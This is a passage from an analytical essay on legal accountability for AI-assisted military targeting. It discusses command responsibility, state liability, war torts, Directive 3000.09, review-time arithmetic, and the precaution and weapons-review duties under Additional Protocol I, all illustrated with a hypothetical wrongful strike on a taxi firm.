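Under the long-standing doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can also be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, quotes the customary rule. The commander must have had effective control over the subordinates, meaning the practical ability to stop or punish them, must have known or had reason to know that they were committing crimes or about to do so, and must have failed to take all the necessary and reasonable measures available. For military commanders, the ICC uses the phrase "should have known", which Scharf and Bazzy treat as a negligence standard. They add that commanders must look for information reasonably available to them and may not simply rely on their subordinates' assurances.

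The colonel seems to meet these conditions easily. He had the audit on his desk, and he could have given the captain more time or told her to open the intercepts. But the rule holds commanders responsible only for crimes their subordinates commit, and the captain committed none, so he is not liable under it. A system whose mistakes are more convincing to honest officers therefore leaves fewer crimes for which their commanders can be held responsible.

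West, a Canadian national security lawyer who served as an armoured officer, thinks fears of an accountability gap are overblown. She argues that commanders must understand how a weapon works, authorise it only for suitable uses and investigate when it goes wrong. If they fail in any of these duties "and a war crime ensues", they are liable. She distinguishes malfunctions, which are unforeseeable hardware failures, from errors, which are unforeseeable software failures. In her view, AI makes errors more likely, but neither malfunctions nor errors involve human fault, so there is no crime to punish.

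This is a fair account of criminal law. But it closes the gap partly by counting only crimes, and the families in the taxi firm were wronged whether or not a crime was committed. Her argument also mostly concerns failures that nobody could have foreseen, whereas the colonel foresaw the failure and may still not be legally responsible.

### Digital subordinates

Scharf and Bazzy, who write mainly about Israel's use of targeting software in Gaza, want courts to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders already have to train their troops, stop them from committing crimes and punish those who do. Under the proposal, training a digital subordinate would mean designing, testing and updating it to follow the law. Commanders would have to monitor it and be able to halt it. Since nobody can discipline software, they would discipline the people behind it. Commanders would be responsible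 for unlawful attacks if they should have known that the system would produce them.

This idea has advantages. The colonel could no longer use the captain's innocence as a defense, because his subordinate would be the system, and he had written notice of its faults. Avoiding reading the audit would not protect a commander either. Courts could adopt the idea without a new treaty, which matters to Scharf and Bazzy because they think that governments are unwilling to sign one and that reopening the Geneva Conventions might weaken them.

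Command responsibility requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and a crime requires a state of mind. Scharf and Bazzy themselves write that AI lacks the capacity for agency or intent. If so, the software has committed no crime for which the colonel could be held responsible as its commander. Alessandra Spadaro, whom Bo cites, makes this objection in the title of a 2023 article, *A Weapon is No Subordinate*.

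A court could drop the requirement and convict the colonel for something his system did that would have been a crime if a person had done it intentionally. That would create a new offence of negligently supervising a machine. Such an offence may be a good idea, but governments should create it openly, because a defendant could fairly complain if judges invented it at his trial by treating a computer program as a soldier.

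The proposal also stretches the idea of control. Scharf and Bazzy want to count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders too, each in charge of a different layer of the system. Some of these people influence a strike more than a field officer does. But effective control means being able to stop an attack or punish people for it, and a procurement officer who signed a contract two years earlier can do neither. If everyone involved with the software counts as a commander, more people could be prosecuted, but the problem of many hands would return.

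Scharf and Bazzy's other proposal is to treat the system as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people who contribute to it as accessories. They rely on the ICC's 2014 judgment against Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel leader who helped arm and organise the fighters who attacked the village of Bogoro. The court convicted him as an accessory for knowingly making a significant contribution to a group's crimes. Scharf and Bazzy compare his contribution to supplying or approving a system that carries a known risk of unlawful strikes.

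The comparison with the Katanga case is strained because Katanga helped people who shared a criminal purpose, as the court's statute requires. Nobody in the colonel's headquarters wanted to kill taxi drivers, and a program cannot share a purpose with anyone. Scharf and Bazzy also say that accessory liability would remove the incentive to stay ignorant of how a system works. But if the test is a *knowing* contribution, it strengthens that incentive, since a supplier who never asks lacks the knowledge that liability requires. They later widen the test to people who "should have known", which would fix this problem but move the test even further from the Katanga case.

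The co-perpetrator idea would work better against a commander with bad intentions. If a general used software to produce pretexts for attacks on civilians, ordinary law could already treat engineers who knew and kept supplying it as accessories to the general's crimes.

### Why not strict liability?

Strict liability holds someone liable without proof of intent, knowledge, recklessness or even carelessness. Some lawyers want to apply it to AI in war. Scharf and Bazzy discuss an article by Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake, who would base it on a doctrine from the Yugoslavia tribunal. Under that doctrine, a person who joins a criminal plan is also liable for further crimes that foreseeably result from it.

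Scharf and Bazzy object that this is not strict liability, because the further crimes must be foreseeable. They also find its legal basis weak, since the ICC's statute does not include it and Cambodia's Khmer Rouge tribunal held that customary law had not recognised it by 1975. More broadly, they think serious crimes should require moral fault.

They are right that the captain should not go to prison for a mistake she could not have detected. Jailing her would be unjust, and it would do little to protect the next town, because the next captain would have the same four minutes. It might also lead good officers to avoid targeting work. Sparrow feared the same injustice when he considered making commanders answer for whatever their machines did. But a state suffers no injustice when it pays a family after a blameless accident, since it chose the war and the weapon and can spread the cost among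 its taxpayers.

### What the state owes

A state can be responsible for a strike even if no individual is guilty. West sets out the rules that the International Law Commission, a UN body, published in 2001. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Whatever its armed forces do in a conflict is attributable to it, even if they exceed their orders. The state must then stop the act, make full reparation and, where appropriate, give assurances that it will not happen again.

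State responsibility deals well with the problem of many hands. The families do not have to work out whether the engineer, the captain or the colonel made the decisive mistake, because the armed forces acted for the state, and the state is also answerable for deciding to use the engineer's product. They also do not have to work out how the model reached its output. They do have to show a breach, and an honest mistake after every feasible check is probably not one. But here the colonel knew about the addresses, and the captain could have opened the intercepts in a few more minutes, so the state would have trouble arguing that its staff had done everything feasible to verify the target.

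The families may still get nothing, because the system West describes depends on an injured *state* invoking responsibility. Their government may have lost the war or may not care about them, and in a civil war it may have fired the missile itself. In *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, Donilon, Hathaway and Squires (2026) find that civilians often receive no compensation even for unlawful strikes, and call domestic payment schemes, including the American one, "inconsistent, incomplete, and arbitrary".

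If the auditor had found no fault and the captain had made every check, the strike might have been lawful. In that case, the state would owe the families nothing for the same seven deaths.

### War torts

Crootof proposes filling this accountability gap with "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, such as when a factory negligently injures a passer-by. She argues that the machines of the Industrial Revolution accidentally injured so many strangers that courts had to develop modern tort law, and that autonomous weapons create a similar need. She regards these weapons as useful but dangerous, and tort law suits activities of that kind, whereas criminal law suits acts that society wants to forbid entirely.

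In 2016 she applied the idea to serious violations of the laws of war, for which states would be liable even if nobody had acted wilfully. In *War Torts* (2022) she widened it so that states would pay for civilian harm from lawful attacks as well as unlawful ones. Prosecutors could still charge individuals with war crimes. In *Implementing War Torts* (2023) she argues for a standing system because governments now set up a new body for each crisis, such as the proposed claims commission for Ukraine, and these bodies help only the victims of politically popular causes.

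The taxi drivers' families would have a claim under the 2022 version whether or not the colonel had seen an audit, because they would need to prove only that the state's missile killed their relatives.

War torts would also give militaries a financial reason to check more carefully. Suppose an army's mistaken strikes kill 60 civilians a year and it has to pay $200,000 for each death, a total of $12 million. Extra analysts to open the source reports would cost $4 million a year and halve the deaths, saving the army $6 million in compensation and leaving it $2 million better off. But if the analysts cost $9 million, hiring them would leave the army $3 million worse off. An army that considered only money would not hire them, and 30 more civilians would die each year than if it had. Compensation therefore cannot replace the duty to take precautions, which applies whether or not they save money.

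Ronen warns in *Avoid or compensate?* that liability without fault is likely to disrupt the balance of interests in the laws of war. If armies had to pay even for proportionate harm, a poor state defending itself might be unable to pay for a lawful attack that a rich invader could easily afford. Some commanders might also come to see payment as permission to cause harm.

The main obstacle to making states liable is that they would have to agree to it. Crootof admits that states seem to have little interest in international tort law. Environmental lawyers have negotiated more than a dozen treaties to compensate people for pollution from abroad, but few have come into force. States may be even less willing to accept liability for an air war than for pollution.

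Donilon and colleagues propose compensating any civilian harmed by a state's military operations. Their model is American law, which since the Second World War has required employers or the government to compensate civilian contractors for injury and death from the hazards of war. A single state could adopt the plan without waiting for a treaty, though in the United States, Congress would have to vote money for foreigners harmed by American forces.

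None of these plans gives families everything Sparrow thinks they are owed. A government could compensate the families of seven people killed in a strike without saying who approved it or why. Some families would accept this, and others would consider it an insult.

### Traceability and accountability

Suppose the headquarters keeps a perfect log. It records the software version, both street names, the score of 94, the three minutes and forty seconds the captain spent on the page, and when the colonel opened the audit. Investigators can reconstruct the whole strike in an afternoon. Even so, nobody is held responsible for the deaths, because the captain followed the procedure, the colonel's lawyer explains that no subordinate committed a crime, and the manufacturer had disclosed the error rate.

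Filler distinguishes traceability from accountability. Traceability is the technical ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, using logs and records of where the data came from. Accountability is a moral and legal condition in which a human being has to answer for the consequences. An audit trail is evidence for holding a commander to account, but someone still has to hold the commander to account. Filler expects AI to improve traceability in many cases, since people under stress forget what they saw and why they acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* is less optimistic, noting that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say afterwards who was responsible.

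Accountability can also exist with very little traceability. Filler points to US Navy Regulations, under which a captain is responsible for the ship even while asleep. If a negligent watch causes a collision, the captain loses command, and nobody has to establish what the captain was thinking. The Navy holds captains responsible in this way because they are supposed to build crews that can act responsibly without constant supervision.

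A strict rule of responsibility is easier to defend for a ship's captain than in a criminal court, because the captain risks losing a post rather than their liberty and accepted the rule on taking command. An army could adopt the same rule for targeting. It could name one officer who answers for each system before the first strike, and relieve that officer if the system keeps hitting the wrong locations after a warning, even if no court could convict them.

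Filler worries that AI will work as a "moral car wash", letting leaders feel that a killing was technically authorised and so not really their responsibility. His remedy depends on those same leaders, because the colonel's superior would have to relieve him, and that superior may have been the one demanding targets every four minutes.

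## Doctrine as a remedy

The captain approved the strike on the taxi firm under a four-minute limit set by her colonel's procedure. A military can rewrite such a procedure in an afternoon, without waiting for a treaty, a court or a new software contract, so doctrine is the quickest of the three remedies to adopt and the easiest to drop.

Her army could have required her to open the intercepted calls before approving the strike, or to write down in her own words why the house was a lawful target. It could have taught her that the system confuses similar street names, or barred staff from using the system in that town until engineers fixed the fault. It could also have limited the number of nominations per shift to give her twenty minutes for each. A commander who wants more targets would probably resist this limit more than the other measures.

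Doctrine can also cause automation bias, as the US Army's did when it made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians did, which is encouraging but weak evidence that training helps, because nobody has shown that training explains the difference.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It sets conditions that weapons have to meet. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who ran the responsible policy office and co-wrote the experiments on automation bias, called the revision "not a major policy change". He told reporters that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023).

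The central condition is that designers must leave the people who command and operate a weapon room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over its use. Other conditions are more specific:

- **Testing.** The services have to test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. They also have to watch for later changes in the software or the battlefield that call for new tests.
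- **Limits.** The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator.
- **Display.** The controls must show clearly what the operator has to do and what the system will do by itself. A display like this might have warned the officer who ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003 without realising that one of them would fire.
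- **Training.** The services have to certify that operators know what the system can do, and periodically review whether operators and commanders understand its limits.
- **Senior review.** Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops get them. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the intended setting requires a new review.

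The senior review does not apply to supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack, if they target objects such as missiles and aircraft. A Patriot battery guarding a base seems to qualify, even though Patriots in automatic mode have killed friendly aircrew. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

The larger problem for advisory software is that the directive applies only to weapons. It covers a weapon whose software points out or ranks targets for an operator, but classes that weapon as semi-autonomous and exempts it from senior review. A separate program that summarises intelligence probably falls outside the directive. A language model that falsely reports a rocket store could therefore contribute to more deaths than a small autonomous drone without having gone through any of the directive's tests. CSIS's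 proposal to count some targeting software as a weapon would close part of this gap.

Even where the directive applies, it mainly addresses machines that do something their users did not want. It aims to minimise "unintended engagements", or the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Read literally, this would exclude the strike on the taxi firm, because the captain intended to destroy that house. A more sensible reading would include it, because she intended to attack a militia's relay. But testing whether a missile hits the house an officer selected does not show whether she had good grounds for selecting it.

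### Rival wordings

The directive's glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "fielding", but not "appropriate levels of human judgment". Other governments use different phrases. The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, compares several in a 2026 article on commanders' responsibility for strikes that AI recommends.

| Wording | Who uses it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
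| "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The United States, in Directive 3000.09 | How much judgement is appropriate, and how anyone would check that an operator used it |
| "Appropriate human oversight" | The United Kingdom, in Joint Service Publication 936 (2024) | Whether a person has to make the decision, or only watch and be able to step in |
| "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with "clear human responsibility" | NATO, in principles from 2021 that it revised in 2024 | How the responsible person gets enough time and information to judge well |
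| "Meaningful human control" | 42 states, in a joint statement of September 2025 | How much the person must understand, and whether they must control each attack or may set limits before a battle |

The British position is mixed, because a broader Ministry of Defence policy refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" without specifying what involvement each context requires.

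Suppose an officer has 45 seconds for each target. She sees a photograph and a score, cannot open the reports behind them, and can refuse with one click. A government lawyer could defend this arrangement under the American wording, because the design allows her to refuse, and under the British wording, because she is overseeing the system. Someone who favours meaningful human control would probably object that she controls only whether to click, since she cannot check whether the screen is right. That is the best of these answers, but it relies on an argument about what control requires, not on the phrase "meaningful human control" itself. The phrase doesn't specify how many seconds or which documents she needs, so a government that wanted to use the software could call her control meaningful.

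A national policy can reasonably use a general phrase, as long as someone at a lower level decides what it means for each job. A crew facing an incoming missile has seconds to decide, while a staff planning to bomb an apartment block may have days. A ten-minute minimum for every decision would get the crew killed and might be far too short for the staff.

The Cove argues that Australia has not taken that second step in public. Its defence department published principles for military AI in March 2026, but not the standard a commander must meet when a machine recommends a target. The article maintains that, in practice, Australian officers deployed with allies follow whatever standard the ally has built into the tool. It proposes a published grid of 45 combinations, covering five phases of targeting, three tempos and three roles for AI, and leaves the defence department to decide what belongs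 in each.

### The order to rewrite the directive

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told the secretary of defense to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that, according to CSIS. The deadline fell on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest public one. It may have finished the update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine it approved in April.

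The rewrite could loosen the rules as well as tighten them. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered in January that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that the department would reconsider earlier restraints. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a limited update to the definitions, whereas extending them to targeting software, as some writers want, would be a much larger change.

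The draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would put the human-judgement rule into statute, requiring personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". As Liang describes it, the bill would add some of the detail that the directive lacks. People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The bill would also write the directive's review process into law.

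The House committee's weaker version required the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues, but left most choices to the department. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final bill.

The Senate committee's rule had not become law by 8 December 2026, the date on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The bill's title on research and testing has sections on the Pentagon's weapons-testing office and an alternative route for testing, but none of its section headings mentions human judgement. A bill this large could address the subject elsewhere.

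A statute would last longer than a directive, because a defense secretary could not quietly rewrite it. The records and the collection of near misses would also help investigators considerably. But the proposal would do less about automation bias, because the officer with 45 seconds could still approve everything on the screen, even with a stop button, live monitoring data and a perfect log.

### Ninety seconds at 2.47 a.m.

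The Cove's article describes a situation that an Australian commander might face. At 2.47 in the morning, an ally's system recommends a target with a confidence score of 0.94. Allied analysts whom the commander has never met spent sixteen hours studying the target's routine. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty of them to give advice. No standard procedure covers the case, so the commander makes one up, asking the lawyer whose standard applies and questioning the allied staff over the radio. The strike goes well, which the article attributes to luck.

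It then sketches five procedures that a unit could try before its next exercise.

1. **Call and response.** The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and where the data came from. The commander acknowledges each item by name before authorising the strike.
2. **Bias flag.** Staff mark any target whose data came from an ally or an unknown source, or whose model somebody recently updated. The flag does not stop the strike, but it changes what staff must document and when they must hold a review.
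3. **Second pair of eyes.** Another officer has to authorise riskier strikes, such as those likely to harm civilians or those that an ally's system recommends. The unit sets the threshold and the longest delay it will accept.
4. **Legal script.** The lawyer asks five set questions. They cover whether the evidence shows a lawful target "independent of the AI", whether the expected harm is proportionate, where the data came from, whether Australian rules allow the strike, and what the commander would ask with ten more seconds.
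5. **Review after the strike.** The unit records the model, its score and the evidence that staff used to verify the target. A higher headquarters collects these records and uses them to revise doctrine.

The legal script would have helped the captain most. Her photograph showed an aerial, which a taxi firm might also have, and she had not opened the intercepts. The script would have made her admit that she had almost no evidence independent of the system, and then either open the intercepts or refuse. Call and response would have helped less, because reading a score of 94 aloud does not test it and might make it sound more authoritative.

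Five questions in thirty seconds leaves six seconds for each, which is too little time to verify a building, so the script works only if staff have verified the target beforehand. If they have not, the attack should stop at the lawyer's first question, and the commander must be willing to lose the target.

The value of a second officer depends on what that officer looks at. Suppose a system makes 50 errors and the first officer misses 15. If the second officer reads the source reports without knowing the first officer's decision, and also misses three in ten, four or five errors remain undetected. If the second officer glances at the same screen, trusts the first officer and catches only one in ten, 13 or 14 remain. A unit adopting the rule should therefore specify which documents the second officer must read.

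The article presents all five as drafts and has no trial results for them. It also reminds commanders that they "can say no". Refusing carries little risk in an exercise, but refusing an ally's target during a war could damage an officer's career. Superiors would therefore have to make clear in advance that they will support officers who refuse.

### What the auditors found

Doctrine needs people to write it, teach it and check that others follow it. In a 2021 memorandum, the Pentagon set out six tenets of "Responsible AI" on matters such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence*, published for Congress on 14 October 2026, examines what became of these tenets. By February 2026 the Pentagon was reporting 378 uses of AI.

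NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of ten officials who were helping to build ten of these systems, some of which identify targets automatically. Four officials said that the requirements for their projects were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Six said that their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, which may be a good sign because it shows that the teams were looking for risks.

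Ten projects out of 378 are not enough to establish a failure rate for the whole department. Some were at an early stage, and most of the officials reported taking at least the first steps towards following the tenets. A requirement that departs from a tenet also does not necessarily lead to a wrong strike. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because a system that passed its tests can become unreliable when the enemy changes its behaviour, and a team that has stopped monitoring it may not find out until civilians die.

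Officials told GAO that better access to expertise would help them apply the tenets. The Responsible AI Division helps to manage this teaching. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, notes that the Pentagon chose the division in 2022 to oversee the responsible use of AI. The Pentagon authorised ten posts for the division in 2023 but had filled only three by February 2026, or one person for every 126 reported uses of AI, and was unlikely to fill the rest.

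GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staffing problem and define roles in the forum where officials discuss Responsible AI. The department agreed but had done neither by 22 October. That was only eight days after publication, so the delay shows little about its intentions. A more lasting weakness is that the tenets are only advice. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they come from a memo and are "not a department instruction".

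Senior leaders have also changed what they ask for. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its chief AI officer down a level, from reporting to the deputy secretary to an under secretary. In January 2026 Hegseth issued a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force, with new timelines and measures of how AI affects the mission. According to GAO, the strategy requires Responsible AI to use models without usage policies that might restrict lawful military applications. The department had earlier used "Responsible AI" for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, though even then one purpose was to speed up adoption.

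Hegseth argued in a speech that month that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment". He has a point, since a force that falls behind may lose soldiers, and perhaps a war, for lack of better software. But the need to build quickly doesn't justify leaving the department's seven teaching posts empty. Filling them would cost very little and might help officers use the new tools sooner.

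The proposed cuts to independent testing may matter more. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, independently of the people who build them. Under Directive 3000.09, this office also sets standards for testing autonomous weapons and for collecting data on them once troops have them. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Congress decides the final figure, and the Senate committee wanted to give the office more work. If Congress accepts both changes, the office will have to test more systems with a third of the money.

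The British Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) assesses how mature the ministry's own practices are, but not the wider effects of adopting AI. A ministry could do well on such an assessment without knowing how many wrong targets its reviewers catch. It could find out by planting known errors in exercises and counting how many the reviewers miss.

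### Minutes per target

Even a good procedure fails if staff have no time to follow it. Suppose 20 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift and have to review 1,000 targets. They have 240 working hours between them, or 14,400 minutes, which comes to 14.4 minutes for each target. In general,

minutes per target = reviewers × hours × 60 ÷ targets

The figure of 14.4 includes no time for meals, briefings or waiting for files to load, and it holds only if the targets arrive at an even rate.

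| Situation | Minutes of one reviewer's time per target |
|---|---|
| 20 reviewers, 12 hours, 1,000 targets | 14.4 |
| Meals and briefings take a quarter of the shift | 10.8 |
| Meals and briefings take a quarter, and two officers review every target | 5.4 |
| 500 targets arrive within two hours | 4.8 for each of those |

Fourteen minutes may be enough to read a short file, but probably not to request and study a new photograph. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, these reviewers can handle 480 targets a day. To check all 1,000, the headquarters would need 42 reviewers.

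The real pace may be easier or harder than this. The American strikes on Iran averaged about 342 targets a day, which would have given the hypothetical staff 42 minutes for each. But some days were busier than average, reviewers also have to consider targets that are never struck, and the real number of reviewers could have been quite different. At the top speed Bloomberg reported for a Maven operator, each target got 45 seconds.

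Doctrine can allot more review time to the targets that need it most. If the 20 reviewers spend five minutes on each of 800 simple targets, they have 52 minutes for each of the other 200. The difficulty is deciding which targets are simple. If staff sort them by the software's confidence, the taxi firm, with its score of 94, gets a five-minute review. Sorting by the number of people who live nearby would be safer, because a mistake about an isolated radar kills fewer civilians than a mistake about a house in a town.

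Defenders of these systems can reply that AI gives staff more time for checking because it does the slow work of collecting data. This may be true, depending on how many targets the commander then asks for. In another invented case, a reviewer working by hand spends 50 minutes compiling a file and 22 minutes checking it. At 72 minutes per target, 20 reviewers get through 200 a day. Software then cuts the compiling to 5 minutes.

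If the commander still asks for 200 targets a day, each one gets 67 minutes of checking, about three times as much as before. If the commander asks for 1,000, each gets 9.4 minutes, less than half as much. The break-even point is 14,400 ÷ (5 + 22), or about 533 targets a day, above which reviewers have less time to check each target than they did without the software.

This calculation overstates the software's advantage, because a reviewer who compiles a file by hand reads the reports along the way. With software, that reading becomes a separate job. If it takes 20 minutes, the break-even point falls to 14,400 ÷ (5 + 20 + 22), or about 306 targets. The headquarters also has to keep its reviewers. In the American demonstration where 20 people did work that had once taken 2,000, the army could have done a great deal of checking, but only if it had assigned some of the other 1,980 people to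 it.

Extra review time helps only if reviewers can check the software's score against sources such as the original intercepts or a new photograph. The target also has to stay where it is during the review. An arms depot will still be there tomorrow, but a mobile rocket launcher may leave or fire within minutes.

There seems to be no published record of how targeting staffs use the hours that software saves them. They have an incentive to spend those hours on finding more targets, because commanders can count strikes but not the deaths prevented by a longer review of a file. The January strategy's emphasis on speed strengthens that incentive.

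A military could write the limit into doctrine. When the time available to review each planned target fell below a set minimum, the headquarters would have to add reviewers or stop nominating targets. Staff could send urgent threats, such as a launcher preparing to fire, through a faster procedure and review them afterwards. The minimum would sometimes let a real enemy target escape, and people could die as a result. It would also tempt commanders in a hurry to call ordinary targets urgent, so headquarters would have to record how many targets went through the faster procedure and who allowed it.

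## Legal duties before an attack

International law requires attackers to verify their targets, and a headquarters cannot drop this duty as it can drop its own rules, such as a minimum review time. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, lists the precautions that attackers must take. A state can breach the article even if the officer who approved the attack committed no crime, as probably happened in the strike on the taxi firm.

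The article requires constant care to spare civilians in every military operation. Its rules for attacks are more specific.

1. The people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.
2. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it, for instance by using a smaller bomb or waiting until a market has closed.
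3. They must not attack if they should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.
4. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.
5. They must warn civilians in advance if circumstances permit.

Debates about AI mostly concern verification, but software can also affect the other duties. A program that matches weapons to targets will tend to propose the largest bomb if its developers rewarded it only for destroying things. Staff can easily neglect the duty to cancel an attack when a commander approves 200 targets at dawn and the last aircraft arrives at dusk. If a family moves into a targeted house at noon, somebody has to notice and be able to reach the pilot. Software that monitors drone footage could help by alerting staff when people enter a building on the target list.

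The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Protocol, but lawyers widely regard the core of Article 57 as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty.

### What counts as feasible

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, takes its definition of "feasible" from a 1996 protocol on mines. A precaution is feasible if it is practical in the circumstances at the time, considering both military and humanitarian needs.

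AI can make more checks feasible. If software can find every report on a building in a minute, when an analyst once needed a day, a search for evidence against striking it becomes practical, so the law requires it. Staff who use the software to build the case for a strike, but never the case against it, would struggle to claim that they had done everything feasible.

The same software can leave less time for checking. An officer with 45 seconds for each target can do little more than glance at the screen. Human Rights Watch argues that a military cannot excuse missing precautions by pointing to time pressure it created itself. If feasibility depended only on what the officer could do in those 45 seconds, an army could reduce its legal duty by sending her more targets. The wording of Article 57 also supports the argument, because it binds the people who plan attacks as well as those who decide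 on them, so a colonel who sets the pace has to be able to justify it.

Human Rights Watch cites legal scholars rather than a court for this argument, and it is unclear how far the argument applies. Every army chooses its own tempo to some extent, and speed is a legitimate military consideration. A surprise offensive may end a war sooner, with fewer deaths. If the law disregarded all self-imposed time pressure, almost any fast offensive would be unlawful. A narrower test, based on what the attacker would lose by waiting, is easier to defend. The enemy creates the pressure when its launcher is about to fire, but when staff rush a strike on a fixed depot, the pressure comes only from their own schedule.

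Shortages can hide this kind of choice. Suppose a headquarters has enough drones to take new photographs of 30 targets a day, and its software nominates 300. For each of the other 270, an officer can truthfully say that no drone was available. But the commander could have sent the drones to the houses in town first and left out the isolated radars, or postponed the strikes that most needed a photograph. Each missing photograph looks unavoidable by itself, but the overall shortfall results from a decision about how long the list should be. Since the commander planned the whole list, Article 57 ought to cover that decision as well.

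### When the officer cannot see the sources

In the taxi-firm case, the captain could have opened the intercepted calls. Suppose instead that they came from an ally who refused to release them. She would then have a photograph of an aerial, a score of 94 and a note that the intercepts exist. Human Rights Watch argues that such an officer cannot comply with the rules on distinction and proportionality, because she has only the system's account of events and no way to test it.

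This is too strong as a general rule. Commanders have long acted on reports from informants they could not meet and from agencies that hide their methods. But they could usually ask someone who knew the source how often it had been right. The captain can make similar checks. An allied officer with access can read the intercepts and answer her questions. She can look for evidence that does not depend on the system, such as a new photograph or a business directory. She can also ask how often the system has been wrong about this kind of target in this kind of town, although a low error rate would be weak evidence about this particular house.

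If the captain can do none of this and doubt remains, Article 52 of the Protocol requires her to presume that a house, school or other normally civilian building is not in military use. Not every state accepts this presumption as customary law. Where it applies, she should refuse the target, because a score of 94 does not overcome the presumption when nobody has told her what the score measures.

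Some of this opacity is within the military's control. Human Rights Watch separates technical opacity, such as a model whose reasoning nobody can read, from opacity caused by classification, trade secrets, poor documentation, or a lack of time or training. No officer can make a neural network readable during a shift, but an army that withholds intercepts from its own reviewers without a good reason can hardly argue that reading them was not feasible. It is also plainly feasible to check a language model's summary for hallucinations by opening the eleven reports it summarised, when those reports are on file and the target is a depot that will not move.

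### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of the same Protocol applies long before an attack. When a state studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not set out a procedure, but reviewers generally ask questions like these.

1. Is it a weapon, a means of warfare or a method of warfare? If not, the review ends here.
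2. Does a treaty ban it outright, as treaties ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers?
3. Is it of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, to strike without distinction or to have effects that nobody can limit?
4. Could troops use it lawfully in the conditions they expect? To answer this, reviewers need results from tests that resemble those conditions.
5. Should the state approve it, reject it or approve it with limits, such as use only at sea?

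A tool that summarises intelligence may never receive a legal review, because a lawyer could classify it as office software. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, note that adapted civilian software blurs the scope of a review. They argue that reviews should cover "means and methods" of warfare as well as weapons, and they treat advisory systems as falling within Article 36. That makes sense for a system that ranks targets, because it changes how an army decides what to bomb. Extending reviews to every program an analyst uses is less convincing, since that would include spreadsheets. One workable test might be whether staff regularly rely on the output when they decide what to attack.

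A tool can cross that line when its use changes. Assaad and Dorsey cite Project Maven's video-analysis software, which operators later repurposed for targeting. They call this "intention creep" and think it should trigger a new review. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* draws on cyber weapons for guidance on which AI tools need a review and when a learning system needs another.

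The model may also change while its job stays the same. Some systems keep learning after delivery, and vendors replace others with new versions. Repeating the basic tests need not take much work. If reviewers want to be 95 percent confident that a model misstates its sources in fewer than 1 percent of its summaries, they have to check about 300 summaries, even if they find no errors. A model with a 1 percent error rate would have about a 5 percent chance of producing 300 summaries without an error (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the vendor updates the model every month, reviewers would check 3,600 summaries a year. At 15 minutes each, that would take 900 hours, or roughly half of one analyst's working year. Repeating the test for every language, region and type of report would take longer, but the cost would still be small compared with that of an air campaign.

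Many governments may not even do the first review. The Protocol has more than 170 parties, but only a minority are known to have a regular review procedure. Article 36 does not oblige states to publish the results, so outsiders usually cannot find out whether a state reviewed a particular targeting system or what its lawyers concluded.

A completed review might not prevent wrongful strikes either. Assaad and Dorsey think that Israeli targeting systems used in Gaza could in principle have passed one. They see the problem less in the systems' design than in how staff used them, including to produce so many targets. A reviewer who asks whether troops could use such a system lawfully will often have to say yes, because a careful staff with enough time could lawfully use almost any list of possible targets.

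### Legal checks throughout a system's life

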